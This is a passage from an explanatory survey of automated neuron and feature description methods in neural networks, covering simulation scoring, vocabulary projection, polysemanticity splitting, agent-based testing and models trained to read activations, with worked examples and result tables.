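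| Image | Unit's activation | CLIP score for "animal" | CLIP score for "stripes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| zebra | 9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| tiger | 8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| brown horse | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| striped shirt | 7 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The scores for "stripes" follow the unit's activations much more closely, so the unit gets that label. To add a concept to the list, you only need to type its name, whereas Network Dissection would need someone to mark the concept in many images. CLIP-Dissect can only assign labels from its list, and it ignores which part of the image activates the unit.

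Bai and colleagues proposed Describe-and-Dissect, which has no list and writes its own descriptions:

1. Find the images that most excite the unit. The image collection includes close-up crops of the regions where activation is strongest, so that small details aren't lost.
2. Have an image-to-text model, BLIP, write a caption for each of these images. A language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, then summarizes what the captions have in common and suggests five candidate descriptions.
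3. Have an image generator, Stable Diffusion, make ten new images for each candidate. Run all of them through the subject network and rank them by the unit's activation. The winning candidate is the one whose images rank highest, with an adjustment for how closely they resemble the original top-activating images.

The third step helps to distinguish between things that often appear together in photographs. If a unit's top-activating images all show sharks swimming, the unit might be responding to the shark or to the blue water. Generated images of empty blue water can help to show which, because they will rank low if the unit's response depends on the shark. However, the generator will probably put blue water around its sharks too, which makes the test less conclusive. The step also can't produce a correct description if none of the five candidates is right.

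In a large crowdsourced study, people chose descriptions from Describe-and-Dissect as the best more than twice as often as those from the strongest rival. Its advantage was especially large in the middle layers, where single words tend to fit units poorly. These preferences are mainly evidence that the descriptions are plausible. The third step gives better evidence of faithfulness because a description can fail it.

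### Explain, simulate, score

For language models, the most influential procedure comes from Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, a study by a team at OpenAI. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) still calls it the dominant framework for automated interpretability. The subject network was GPT-2 XL, and GPT-4 both wrote the descriptions and tested them. The procedure has three steps:

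1. Explain. Run 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens each through the subject network and record every neuron's activation on every token. For each neuron, take the five excerpts with the highest activations. GPT-4 sees these excerpts together with the activation on each token, rescaled to run from 0 to 10, and writes a short description.
2. Simulate. GPT-4 now sees only the description and some new excerpts. For each token in them it predicts the neuron's activation, again from 0 to 10. The prediction is an average weighted by probability, so if GPT-4 gives 8 and 10 an equal chance, it is 9.
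3. Score. Compute the correlation between the predicted and the true activations. This is the simulation score.

The second step makes the description testable, because a model given only the description cannot predict the neuron's activations well unless the description contains the relevant information.

Suppose the description is "names of months" and a new excerpt contains the words "meet in March or spring":

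| Token | True activation | Predicted activation |
|---|---|---|
| meet | 0 | 0 |
| in | 0 | 1 |
| March | 8 | 9 |
| or | 0 | 0 |
| spring | 2 | 0 |

Both columns have an average of 2. Subtracting it leaves −2, −2, 6, −2, 0 for the true activations and −2, −1, 7, −2, −2 for the predictions. The correlation is the sum of the products of these pairs, divided by the square root of the product of their sums of squares:

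simulation score = (4 + 2 + 42 + 4 + 0) / √(48 × 62) = 52 / 54.6 ≈ 0.95

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the true activations, and a score near 0 means they don't track the activations. In this example, the description omitted the neuron's weaker response to "spring" and still scored 0.95, because "March" alone contributes 42 of the 52 in the numerator. A high score mostly shows that the description identifies the strongest activations.

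The score also depends on the text used for the test. Many neurons are rarely active, so a random excerpt may contain almost nothing to predict. Bills and colleagues therefore also tested neurons on a mixture of top-activating and random excerpts, according to *Automated Interpretability*, a set of class notes on the study (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024). In principle, GPT-4 could write descriptions that help it predict activations but make no sense to a person. The notes also report that Bills and colleagues checked for this and found that people preferred the descriptions with higher scores.

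They also defined a second score, which uses the subject network's output. They replaced a neuron's activations with the simulated ones and measured how much the network's predictions of the next token changed. They then compared this with the change from replacing the activations with the neuron's average:

ablation score = 1 − (change with simulated activations / change with average activation)

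If the simulated activations change the predictions by 0.02 and the average changes them by 0.08, the ablation score is 1 − 0.02/0.08 = 0.75. This score takes a lot of computation, so Bills and colleagues mostly used the correlation, which they considered a reasonable substitute.

### The neurons of GPT-2 XL

Bills and colleagues published a description and a score for each of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), which reuses their data, reports an average score of 0.15. OpenAI reported that slightly more than 1,000 neurons, about 0.3% of the total, had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, and that most of these neurons were "not very interesting". The best-explained neurons were mostly in early layers, and scores tended to fall with depth.

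A low score doesn't show whether GPT-4 wrote a bad description, made bad predictions from a good one, or was given a neuron that has no short description. There is some evidence for each of these. GPT-4's descriptions were often too broad, and they scored worse than human ones. Scores improved with more capable explainer models, and also when GPT-4 proposed possible counterexamples to its own description and revised it after seeing the neuron's activations on them. Larger simulators made better predictions, but even GPT-4 did not match people at the task. The human descriptions also scored poorly, which suggests that many of these neurons are hard to describe briefly.

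Bills and colleagues also searched for mixtures of neurons that GPT-4 could describe. They started from a random mixture, had GPT-4 describe it, adjusted the mixture to fit the simulated activations better, and repeated these steps. In layer 10, the resulting mixtures scored 0.72 on average, compared with 0.15 for the layer's neurons. GPT-4 can evidently write a high-scoring description when there is something simple to describe. But because the search was designed to raise the score, the result does not show that GPT-2 XL uses these mixtures.

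OpenAI acknowledged several limitations. A neuron may respond to many distinct things, or to a single thing that people have no word for. The descriptions cover only which inputs activate a neuron, so a neuron that is active on full stops would get the same description whether it helps the network capitalize the next word or count sentences. The descriptions also don't explain how the subject network produces the activations. They report a correlation, which may not hold on unfamiliar kinds of text.

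*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) found that even the descriptions with the best scores had high error rates, and that the neurons had little or no causal effect of the kind the descriptions suggested.

### Writing many descriptions and keeping the best

In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) at the non-profit research lab Transluce improved on the procedure mainly by having the explainer model try more than once. They studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 458,752 neurons. Because these neurons are gated, the researchers described each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. The two can be related. For example, one neuron's most negative activations were on texts about the north-west coast of the United States, and its most positive ones were on words such as "Eastern" and "east coast".

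Repeated attempts can produce a much better description, as they did for neuron 8883 in layer 31. Its top-activating examples included a notice to shareholders, a software bug report, and texts in Russian and Italian. The explainer model's first attempt mentioned technical or context-specific words and scored 0.04. The second, about capital letters such as "A" and "B", scored 0.28. The third listed word fragments including "ab", "stab" and "LAB" and scored 0.86. Two more attempts scored below 0.1. The texts shared a spelling pattern but not a subject, and four of the five attempts missed the pattern or identified only part of it.

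With 25 attempts for each pole of each neuron, there were almost 23 million descriptions to score. Simulating activations for all of them with a large model would have been too slow, so Choi and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to predict activations directly from a description and a text. They didn't yet have accurate descriptions to train it on, so they trained a first simulator on randomly chosen descriptions, used it to pick out the better ones, and trained a second simulator on those.

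The last stage is distillation, which means training one model on the selected outputs of another:

1. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote 50 descriptions for each pole of 2,000 neurons.
2. Choi and colleagues kept the description with the highest simulation score in each case and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini to produce it at the first attempt.
3. The fine-tuned model wrote 25 descriptions for each pole of every neuron, and the best of these went into a public database.
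4. Choi and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the database descriptions of 8,000 neurons. It scored slightly higher than the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini.

After distillation, the best of 50 descriptions from the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini matches the best of about 150 from the original. For the whole database, writing the descriptions cost about $16,000 and scoring them cost $5,000, or roughly 4.6 cents per neuron in total.

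Choi and colleagues compared the quality of automatic descriptions of 100 random neurons with that of descriptions by a human expert. On texts not used to choose the descriptions, the automatic ones scored 0.61 on average and the human ones 0.55. The expert was one of the researchers and had scored highest of the four people who tried the task. The expert spent an average of 3.6 minutes on each neuron and could revise a description after seeing its score.

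That is an impressive result for a cheap method, but it may not mean that the explainer model is better than an expert at interpreting neurons. The model had 25 attempts per neuron, while the expert made about three. The simulator had also been trained on automatic descriptions, so their style might have raised their scores. When Choi and colleagues used a larger simulator that they hadn't fine-tuned, the scores fell to 0.38 for the automatic descriptions and 0.34 for the expert's, which narrowed the gap. In addition, 20 of the 25 excerpts used to score a description were top-activating ones, so the result is limited evidence of how well the descriptions fit weaker activations. Choi and colleagues note that these sometimes matter for the behaviour one wants to explain.

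The two studies used different subject networks, texts and simulators, so the rise from 0.15 to 0.61 does not mean that descriptions became four times better. Changing only the simulator lowered the score from 0.61 to 0.38.

### Does the wording of the prompt matter?

Bills and colleagues' prompt for the explainer model listed every token on its own line next to its activation, which made the text hard to follow. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) tests four simpler formats. The "summary" format gives the text as normal prose, followed by a list of the tokens with high activations. The "highlight" format puts square brackets around those tokens instead, as in "meet in [March] or spring". The other two formats combine these, and one of them adds the activation values.

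They tested the formats on randomly chosen neurons of GPT-2 XL, with either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 as the explainer model:

| Prompt format | Average length in tokens | Simulation score, GPT-3.5 | Simulation score, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2,338 | 0.096 | 0.121 |
| Summary | 959 | 0.125 | 0.124 |
| Highlight | 886 | 0.113 | 0.124 |
| Highlight and summary | 1,032 | 0.124 | 0.119 |
| Highlight, summary and values | 1,360 | 0.109 | 0.122 |

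With GPT-3.5, every new format scored higher than the original, and the summary format raised the score by about 30%. With GPT-4, the differences were not statistically significant. Human ratings followed the same pattern. Five of the researchers rated descriptions from 1 to 5 without knowing which prompt had produced them. For GPT-3.5, the average rating rose from 3.49 with the original format to 4.31 with the summary format. For GPT-4, the averages were 4.37 with the original format and 4.40 with the summary format.

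GPT-3.5 wrote worse descriptions when it had more information. Its two lowest scores came from the original format and the longest new one, which both include exact activation values. The numbers seem to make the text harder for a weaker model to process, whereas GPT-4 works well with either format. The simpler prompts are still worth using with a strong model, because they cost less than half as much. But none of the formats came close to solving the main problem, since the best average score in the table is 0.125.

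Choi and colleagues obtained similar results with GPT-4o-mini. Highlighting tokens gave higher scores than listing activations, under both the fine-tuned and the ordinary simulator. Including more worked examples in the prompt made the descriptions worse, as did asking the model to reason step by step before answering, though both are common ways to improve a language model's answers. They suspect that both techniques make the model's attempts more alike, which reduces the benefit of choosing the best of many. That can't be the full explanation, because extra examples lowered the score even when the model made only one attempt.

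### More recent explainers

Since then, researchers have mostly tried to improve descriptions by having the explainer model do more work on each neuron. In *NeuronScope* (2026), several copies of a language model, each with a different role, propose what a neuron might respond to, separate the proposals into distinct meanings, and revise them after comparing them with the neuron's activations. Its descriptions predicted activations in three openly available language models better than descriptions written in a single pass. Other systems let the explainer model design its own experiments on a unit.

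It is hard to say which explainer is best because studies use different subject networks and simulators, and the simulation score has known biases. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, points out that the score is too lenient towards broad descriptions, such as "the word 'stop'" for a unit that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues write in *Beyond Top Activations* that human ratings are noisy and expensive and usually cover only the inputs with the highest activations, and that it remains unclear which methods produce the most accurate descriptions.

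## Can a description cover a unit's effects and its several meanings?

A description based only on the inputs that activate a unit most strongly can miss the unit's effect on the output and any meanings that rarely appear among those inputs. Researchers look for a unit's effects by examining its weights and its connections to other units. They look for its other meanings by splitting its weights into parts, describing several groups of inputs separately, or testing the unit on newly written inputs. These methods add information, but some of the reported gains come from having several descriptions to choose from.

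### Projecting weights onto the vocabulary

A language model has a fixed list of numbers for every token in its vocabulary. To score a possible next token, it multiplies that token's list, entry by entry, with the final residual stream and adds up the results. A neuron's output vector has the same length as these lists, so one can do the same calculation with the output vector alone:

z = wU

where w is the output vector, each column of U is one token's list, and z contains a score for every token. This is vocabulary projection. When the neuron's activation is positive, it raises the tokens with the highest scores most and lowers those with the lowest scores most.

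Take the imaginary neuron from earlier that is active on French phrases but pushes a chatbot back towards English. Suppose the residual stream has only three entries and the neuron's output vector is (0.2, −0.1, 0.4):

| Token | Token's list | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | (1, 2, 1) | 0.2 − 0.2 + 0.4 | 0.4 |
| cat | (1, −2, −1) | 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.4 | 0 |
| le | (−2, 2, 0) | −0.4 − 0.2 + 0 | −0.6 |

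The neuron promotes "the" and suppresses "le". A developer who had seen this would have had good reason not to switch the neuron off. Calculating these effects doesn't require running the network on any text, so doing it for every neuron takes little compute.

Projecting a neuron's output weights onto the vocabulary shows only its direct effect on the output. Later layers process what the neuron adds to the residual stream and may amplify, cancel or transform it. The projection is therefore usually more informative for neurons in late layers. When a gated neuron's activation is negative, it suppresses the tokens that the projection lists as promoted, and promotes those listed as suppressed.

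### Combining input and output evidence

In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) gave an explainer model the top tokens from a unit's vocabulary projection, alone or with the unit's top-activating examples. To test a description, they had a language model write five sentences that should activate the unit strongly and five that should not.

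*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) reports that descriptions based on both kinds of evidence did better than descriptions based on either alone. The output evidence even helped describe what excites a unit. By contrast, Gur-Arieh and colleagues found no significant improvement from rewording the prompt that turns the projected tokens into a description.

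The combined descriptions can still be poor. In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) tested them on neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They had a language model write texts to fit each description, then compared the neuron's activation on these texts with its activation on random ones. Their score, the AUC, is the share of pairs of one fitting and one random text in which the fitting text activates the neuron more, so guessing would give 0.5. The combined descriptions scored 0.55, which is not clearly better than chance for a sample of 60 neurons. The test averaged activations over each text, which may have lowered the scores of descriptions for neurons that respond to single words.

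### Following a unit's connections

*Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents two methods that also use a unit's connections to other units. Both work on transcoders, which are added models that imitate an MLP block using a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The results are therefore about transcoder features, not the network's own neurons.

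WeightLens describes a feature without a dataset or an explainer model:

1. Project the feature's input weights onto the tokens' input embeddings and its output weights onto the vocabulary. Keep only tokens whose scores are far from the average.
2. Find features in earlier layers with unusually strong connections to this one, and add the tokens that describe them to the list of candidates.
3. Run each candidate input token through the network and keep it only if it activates the feature.

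The third step makes the method stricter than vocabulary projection alone, but that step checks only the input tokens. Golimblevskaia and colleagues had no comparable check for the output tokens, which they say can be noisy.

WeightLens produced a validated description for 58.8% of features in GPT-2 Small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. In Gemma, language models were generally better at writing activating texts from these descriptions than from ones based on top-activating examples. But the features also activated on more texts that did not fit the description, probably because many features respond to context as well as to particular tokens. Descriptions based on activations were poor for the features that WeightLens could not describe.

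CircuitLens is meant for features that depend on context. A feature may be active on the word "the" because of a word several tokens earlier, which a list of activations wouldn't show. CircuitLens traces which earlier tokens contributed through the attention heads, hides the rest, and gives the explainer model only the remaining pattern. It also has the network continue the text for 15 tokens and marks those the feature helped produce. A description of inputs alone would have missed the main effect of one feature in layer 21 of Gemma, which was active on "on" and certain verbs but mainly produced phrases such as "the basis of" and "based on".

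The output analysis takes a lot of compute because every generated token needs a forward and a backward pass through the network. It also revealed few direct effects from early layers. When the researchers changed a feature's activation, the output rarely moved much in the direction the description implied, whichever method had produced the description. They suggest that other features compensate for the change, but the descriptions of effects still have less causal support than the descriptions of inputs.

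### Splitting one neuron's weights

If a neuron has several meanings, its vocabulary projection mixes them in one list of tokens. Avrahamy and colleagues developed ROTATE to split a neuron's weight vector into parts with clearer lists. It relies on kurtosis, which measures how far a few extreme values dominate a set of numbers:

kurtosis = average of ((z − mean) / standard deviation)⁴ − 3

Suppose the vocabulary has ten tokens. If five score 1 and five score −1, the excess kurtosis is −2. If one scores 3 and the other nine score −1/3, the excess kurtosis is about 5.1, although both sets have the same mean and standard deviation. The second set is easier to interpret because one token scores far above the rest.

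High kurtosis seems to correlate with having a single meaning. In two language models, other researchers had already identified neurons that each encode one concept. Compared with random neurons from the same layers, these neurons had a median kurtosis at the 90th percentile in Llama-2-7B and at the 95th in OLMo-7B.

ROTATE starts from a neuron's weight vector w and looks for a vector v of the same length that minimizes

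−λ log(1 + kurtosis of vU) + 1 − cos(w, v)

The first term rewards a sharply peaked token list. The rest penalizes v for pointing away from w, which discourages the search from finding a clear meaning unrelated to the neuron. λ sets the balance between the two. After finding a vector, ROTATE masks the tokens that stand out in its list and searches again, 50 times for each weight vector. Avrahamy and colleagues call the results vocabulary channels. The search needs only the network's weights, but the researchers used both the tokens and top-activating examples to write a description of each channel.

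They compared the channels with SAE features on 100 random neurons from each of four layers. For each neuron, they picked the SAE features whose directions were most similar to its weights. In the first test, a language model wrote texts that fitted a description and texts that didn't, and the description passed if the fitting texts activated the neuron significantly more. In the second test, another language model saw a text that strongly activated the neuron and had to pick the matching description from five.

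| Test and method | Llama-3.1, layer 18 | Llama-3.1, layer 22 | Gemma-2, layer 4 | Gemma-2, layer 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions that passed: ROTATE | 71% | 58% | 46% | 47% |
| Descriptions that passed: best SAE method | 49% | 46% | 34% | 37% |
| Descriptions that passed: random baseline | 25% | 20% | 17% | 24% |
| Texts matched correctly: ROTATE | 55% | 49% | 55% | 60% |
| Texts matched correctly: best SAE method | 44% | 41% | 42% | 49% |
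| Texts matched correctly: random baseline | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

ROTATE did better in every layer, but more than half of its descriptions in Gemma failed the first test. The comparison also favours ROTATE because it was designed to split up individual neurons, while the researchers adapted the SAEs to this task after they had been trained to reconstruct the residual stream. The result doesn't show that SAE features are worse explanations of the network as a whole.

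An ablation test examined whether different channels control different parts of a neuron's behaviour. The researchers removed one channel from the neuron's gate weights:

w_ablated = w − (w · v)v

Suppose w is (3, 4) and the two channels are (1, 0) and (0, 1). An input of (2, 0) gives a gate value of 3 × 2 + 4 × 0 = 6. Removing the first channel leaves weights of (0, 4) and a gate value of 0, whereas removing the second leaves (3, 0) and a gate value of 6. In real neurons, removing the channel most aligned with an input likewise brought the neuron's activation close to zero, while removing another channel left it almost unchanged. Some of this difference was inevitable because the researchers had assigned each input to the channel that aligned with it best.

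To study outputs, they inserted a neuron's output vector into a prompt that led the model to describe the vector's content. Removing a channel made its tokens 87–90% less frequent in the answers, while removing a different channel made them 14–24% more frequent on average, with large variation. This is good evidence that the channels hold separable information, but it doesn't show how they affect the model's output on ordinary text.

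Avrahamy and colleagues merged ROTATE's channel descriptions into one description for each sign of a neuron's activation. They compared these with the descriptions that Choi and colleagues had chosen from many attempts, using a language model to judge which better explained why a given text activated the neuron. On texts ranked 100th to 500th by activation, the judge preferred the ROTATE descriptions 63–69% of the time. Against descriptions that combined top-activating examples with vocabulary projection, ROTATE was nearly tied on the top 100 texts and did better on the next 400. This suggests that descriptions based on the strongest activations omit meanings that appear at moderate ones.

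### Describing groups of inputs

PRISM, a method by Kopf and colleagues, instead uses a unit's inputs to identify its several meanings. It samples 1,000 text excerpts from the top 1% of the unit's activations, which cover a wider range than a handful of top examples. A language model converts each excerpt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and k-means clustering uses these lists to sort the excerpts into k groups. An explainer model then describes each group from the 20 excerpts in it that activate the unit most strongly.

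The user sets the number of groups, k, in advance. Kopf and colleagues chose 5, so PRISM produces five descriptions even for a unit with one meaning. If a neuron responds only to names of months, the groups might be months in recipes, court rulings, travel blogs and so on. For one SAE feature, all five descriptions referred to time and differed only in context. PRISM therefore measures how similar the descriptions are and treats a unit as polysemantic if they differ a lot.

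The researchers varied k for neurons in GPT-2 XL:

| Number of groups | AUC of the best description | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.61 |

With more groups, the best description improves but the average one gets worse. Some groups capture a specific pattern, while others are pieces of one coherent pattern and are hard to tell apart. The best score also rises because there are more attempts.

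In Kopf and colleagues' headline comparison, PRISM's best score is 0.85, while Bills and colleagues' single descriptions score 0.64. But when Kopf and colleagues gave each neuron five descriptions belonging to other neurons, the best of the five still scored 0.65, about the same as one description written for the neuron. PRISM's descriptions clearly contain information about the neuron, since 0.85 is well above 0.65, but the gain from describing several meanings is smaller than the headline comparison suggests. Even with a single group, PRISM scored 0.75, so part of its advantage may come from its wider sample of excerpts or its newer explainer model.

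PRISM takes about nine minutes per unit on one high-end graphics processor. At that rate, describing every neuron in GPT-2 XL would take more than five years.

*NeuronScope* groups pieces of explanations instead of input texts, and it does not fix the number of groups. It splits its broad initial explanations into single conditions, such as "activates when '#' starts a comment". The HDBSCAN algorithm then groups conditions that are close in meaning, with at least two in each group. This gave an average of 4.5–5.5 meanings per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, but only 2.2–2.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B.

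These counts depend on how the explainer model words its explanations. For one Llama neuron, the final list had six descriptions, all about programming. Several overlapped, such as those for the "#" that starts a comment and for the beginning of a comment line. The list no longer included a different meaning from the first explanation, about words such as "Calculate" and "Compute".

NeuronScope then revises the description of each group up to five times, writing eight candidates each time and keeping the one that best predicts the neuron's activations. This raised the average correlation by 0.05–0.10 compared with the same method without revision. For a neuron with five meanings, this can require writing and scoring 200 candidates. The study covered only the 200 most frequently active neurons in each layer, so the results may not apply to neurons that are rarely active.

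Grouping by meaning can separate texts that activate a unit for the same reason. CircuitLens therefore groups inputs by the earlier features and attention heads that contributed to the activation. If one text has contributors A, B and C and another has B, C and D, they share two of the four contributors, so their similarity is 0.5. The algorithm joins inputs that are similar enough and doesn't need a preset number of groups. In Gemma-2-2B, it found an average of 1.05 groups per feature in layer 0, 4.5 in layer 7 and about 3 in layers 12 and 21. But Golimblevskaia and colleagues note that some groups seem to be parts of a larger circuit, and that different settings might give better results.

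With an automatic method, researchers don't choose the number of groups directly, but the method's other settings still influence it. Counting groups is therefore not enough to settle disagreements about how many meanings a typical neuron has.

### Testing descriptions on new inputs

A more active approach is to create inputs that could prove a description wrong. An early example is MAIA, which Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues introduced in 2024 for image networks. MAIA is an agent, meaning a model that chooses and uses tools over several steps. It selects or generates images, observes how a unit responds, and uses the results to plan its next experiment.

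*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) applies the idea to language models, mainly to SAE features in Gemma-2. For each candidate description, an agent writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not. It scores the description on seven measures, looks at where the description did worst, and proposes revisions. If descriptions with clearly different meanings do about equally well, the agent reports all of them and flags the feature as polysemantic.

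The initial description of one feature was about knowledge of technology and troubleshooting. After testing, all four revised descriptions mentioned informal French and ranked above the original. Testing the feature on both English troubleshooting texts and informal French can expose this kind of error, whereas rereading top-activating examples that combine the two cannot.

The overall win rates don't show that revision usually improves a description, although it clearly did in the French example. A revised description came first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But up to four revised descriptions competed with one original. If all five were equally good, a revised one would come first 80% of the time.

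For image networks, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, use a simpler procedure with three stages:

1. Select neurons whose activation at the 99th percentile is more than ten times their median, and take the 20 images that excite each one most. This leaves out neurons without a clear preference.
2. Crop the images to the most active region and group the crops. The number of groups is the one that makes crops most similar within groups and most different between them. CLIP then picks two concepts for each group from a fixed list.
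3. Generate images of each concept and measure its activation rate, the share of these images that activate the neuron more strongly than 99% of ordinary images do. Discard concepts whose rate is below average.

For one neuron, CLIP had suggested both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". The test rejected the first because its activation rate was 26%, and kept the second because its rate was 98%.

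In a ResNet-50 classifier, Ji and colleagues' method had an average activation rate of 73% without its third stage, which discards the concepts that did badly, and 86% with it. The 73% is the fairer figure to compare with CLIP-Dissect's 58%. Discarding wrong concepts is still useful, but it leaves some groups without a description instead of finding a better one.

The test also depends on whether the image generator can produce the right kind of picture. For a network trained on satellite images, the generated pictures differed visibly from real ones in perspective and texture, and the average activation rate fell to 75%.

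Most of these tests still concern what activates a unit. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's agent can also change a feature's activation to see how the output changes, but by default the result doesn't affect a description's ranking.

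## Can a model be trained to read activations directly?

The explainer models in the last two sections describe a unit indirectly, from inputs that excite it or tokens it promotes. A language model can also take the internal vector itself as input and describe it, so the description doesn't depend on which examples someone selected. However, a fluent model can give a plausible description without using the vector.

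### Putting a vector into a prompt

A language model first turns each token of its prompt into a list of numbers called an embedding, which is where the residual stream starts. Researchers can therefore write a prompt with a placeholder, such as "The meaning of the word '?' is", and replace the question mark's embedding with a vector from inside a network. The model then continues the sentence as if the vector were a word.

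*SelfIE* (2024) and *Patchscopes* (2024) read activations with models that had no training for the task. An experiment in *Patchscopes* takes a vector from layer ℓ of model M, at token position i in prompt S, and inserts it into layer ℓ* of model M*, at position i* in prompt T. For example, S could be "She moved to Tokyo", with the vector taken from "Tokyo" at layer 15, and T could be a sentence about the meaning of a word. If M and M* are the same model, the method needs no training. Otherwise, someone has to fit a map that translates M's vectors into M*'s.

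Models that haven't been trained to read activations do so unreliably, since they have never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) tried to recover the topics of scientific papers from activations of Qwen3-4B-Instruct. When prompted directly for the topic, the model responded that the document was empty. A prompt that began like an abstract worked better, but 100 of 500 outputs degenerated into repetition.

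The length of the vector matters too. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, rescale each vector v to the length of the activation h that is already at the placeholder, then add it:

h′ = h + |h| · v / |v|

If h is (3, 4), its length is 5, so a v of (0, 2) gives h′ = (3, 4) + (0, 5) = (3, 9). A v of (0, 200) gives the same result.

### One unit or a whole activation?

The inserted vector can represent a single unit or the whole residual stream at one token. Suppose the residual stream has two entries and is (4, 3) at the word "Tokyo". The SAE feature "city names" has the vector (1, 0), and the feature "Japan" has the vector (0, 1). Multiplying each feature's vector by the residual stream, entry by entry, and summing the products gives an activation of 4 for "city names" and 3 for "Japan".

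A good description of (1, 0) is "city names", which should hold for any text. For (4, 3), a good description is "a city in Japan", but this describes one token in one sentence and doesn't show which unit contributed which part. Describing whole activations is therefore a different task from explaining units, but it can help with explaining them in two ways.

First, it can suggest which units to look at. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) investigated why Claude Opus 4.6 gave 491 as the answer to a sum after a rigged calculator returned 492. Descriptions of whole activations suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance. The researchers then traced the influence of individual features and found that one for numbers ending in 91 outweighed one for numbers ending in 92.

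Second, any text produces whole activations to train on, whereas training on features usually requires a label for each one. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) describes SAE features of one language model with the help of another. It runs the same text through both models and, keeping them fixed, fits an adapter, a small added map Wx + b, that turns the first model's activation at each token into the second's. The adapter can then translate a feature's vector, although it was trained without labelled features.

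### Learning from labelled features

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough study of single features. It mainly studied Llama-3.1-8B, using SAE features of the residual stream as the units. Although the right label for a feature is in principle the description with the highest simulation score, the study took its labels from Neuronpedia, a public database. A language model had written those labels from texts that activate each feature, so the trained explainer learned from the output of the older method, including its mistakes and its focus on inputs.

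For each training example, the explainer model received a prompt such as "At layer 12, ? encodes", with the feature's vector in place of the question mark, and learned to complete it with the feature's label. The researchers trained several language models on this task, including a copy of the subject network. When an explainer's vectors differed in length from the subject network's, they trained a linear map along with the explainer.

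Li, Guo and colleagues tested the explainers on 1,550 features left out of training. They used simulation scores and had a language model rate, from 0 to 1, how closely each description matched the label. They also tried the explainers on whole activations and on differences between the activations for two similar prompts, neither of which appeared in training.

| Explainer | Match with label | Simulation score, features | Simulation score, whole activations | Simulation score, differences |
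|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the subject network) | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.77 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, map fitted beforehand | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, map started at random | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.19 |
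| SelfIE, untrained, best of five vector lengths | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| Neuronpedia label | 1.00 | 0.43 | – | – |

Training clearly helped, and the explainer did more than look up a similar feature. Llama-3.1-8B also learned from few examples. With 1,024 features per layer (0.8% of the total), it reached 71% of its final match with the labels. Qwen3-8B reached only 35% of its final match, which was lower than Llama's.

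Li, Guo and colleagues conclude that models have "privileged access" to their own workings, meaning that a model can learn to explain itself better than other models can, but the results in the table support a weaker claim. Llama-3.1-8B beat Qwen3-8B and a model almost nine times its size, but Llama-3-8B, a different model with a very similar training history, did just as well. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Gemma-2-9B as the subject network, its instruction-tuned version matched the labels better than Gemma-2-9B itself did, scoring 0.57 against 0.43.

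How well an explainer works seems to depend on whether it represents things in the same way as the subject network. On the same texts, Llama-3-8B's activations were 97% similar to those of Llama-3.1-8B, while Qwen3-8B's had almost no similarity to them. Fitting the 70-billion-parameter model's map to matching activations beforehand also raised all its scores, bringing its simulation score on features level with the subject network's. So a copy of the subject network is a convenient explainer, but a closely related model may work as well or better.

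The explainer's simulation score on features was slightly higher than that of the labels it had learned from. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (2026) points out that this is possible because labelling errors partly cancel out over thousands of examples, just as a line fitted to noisy measurements can be closer to the truth than the individual points. Li, Guo and colleagues found direct evidence of label errors when they inspected 100 descriptions that the judge had scored 0. About 44% of these scores were due to wrong or ambiguous labels and about 27% to clear mistakes by the explainer. For example, one feature was active on phrases such as "rather than". Its label mentioned technical and computational terms, while the explainer correctly described comparisons and contrasts.

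These results don't yet extend to neurons. In early experiments, Li, Guo and colleagues found that explainers did poorly on vectors from outside the residual stream.

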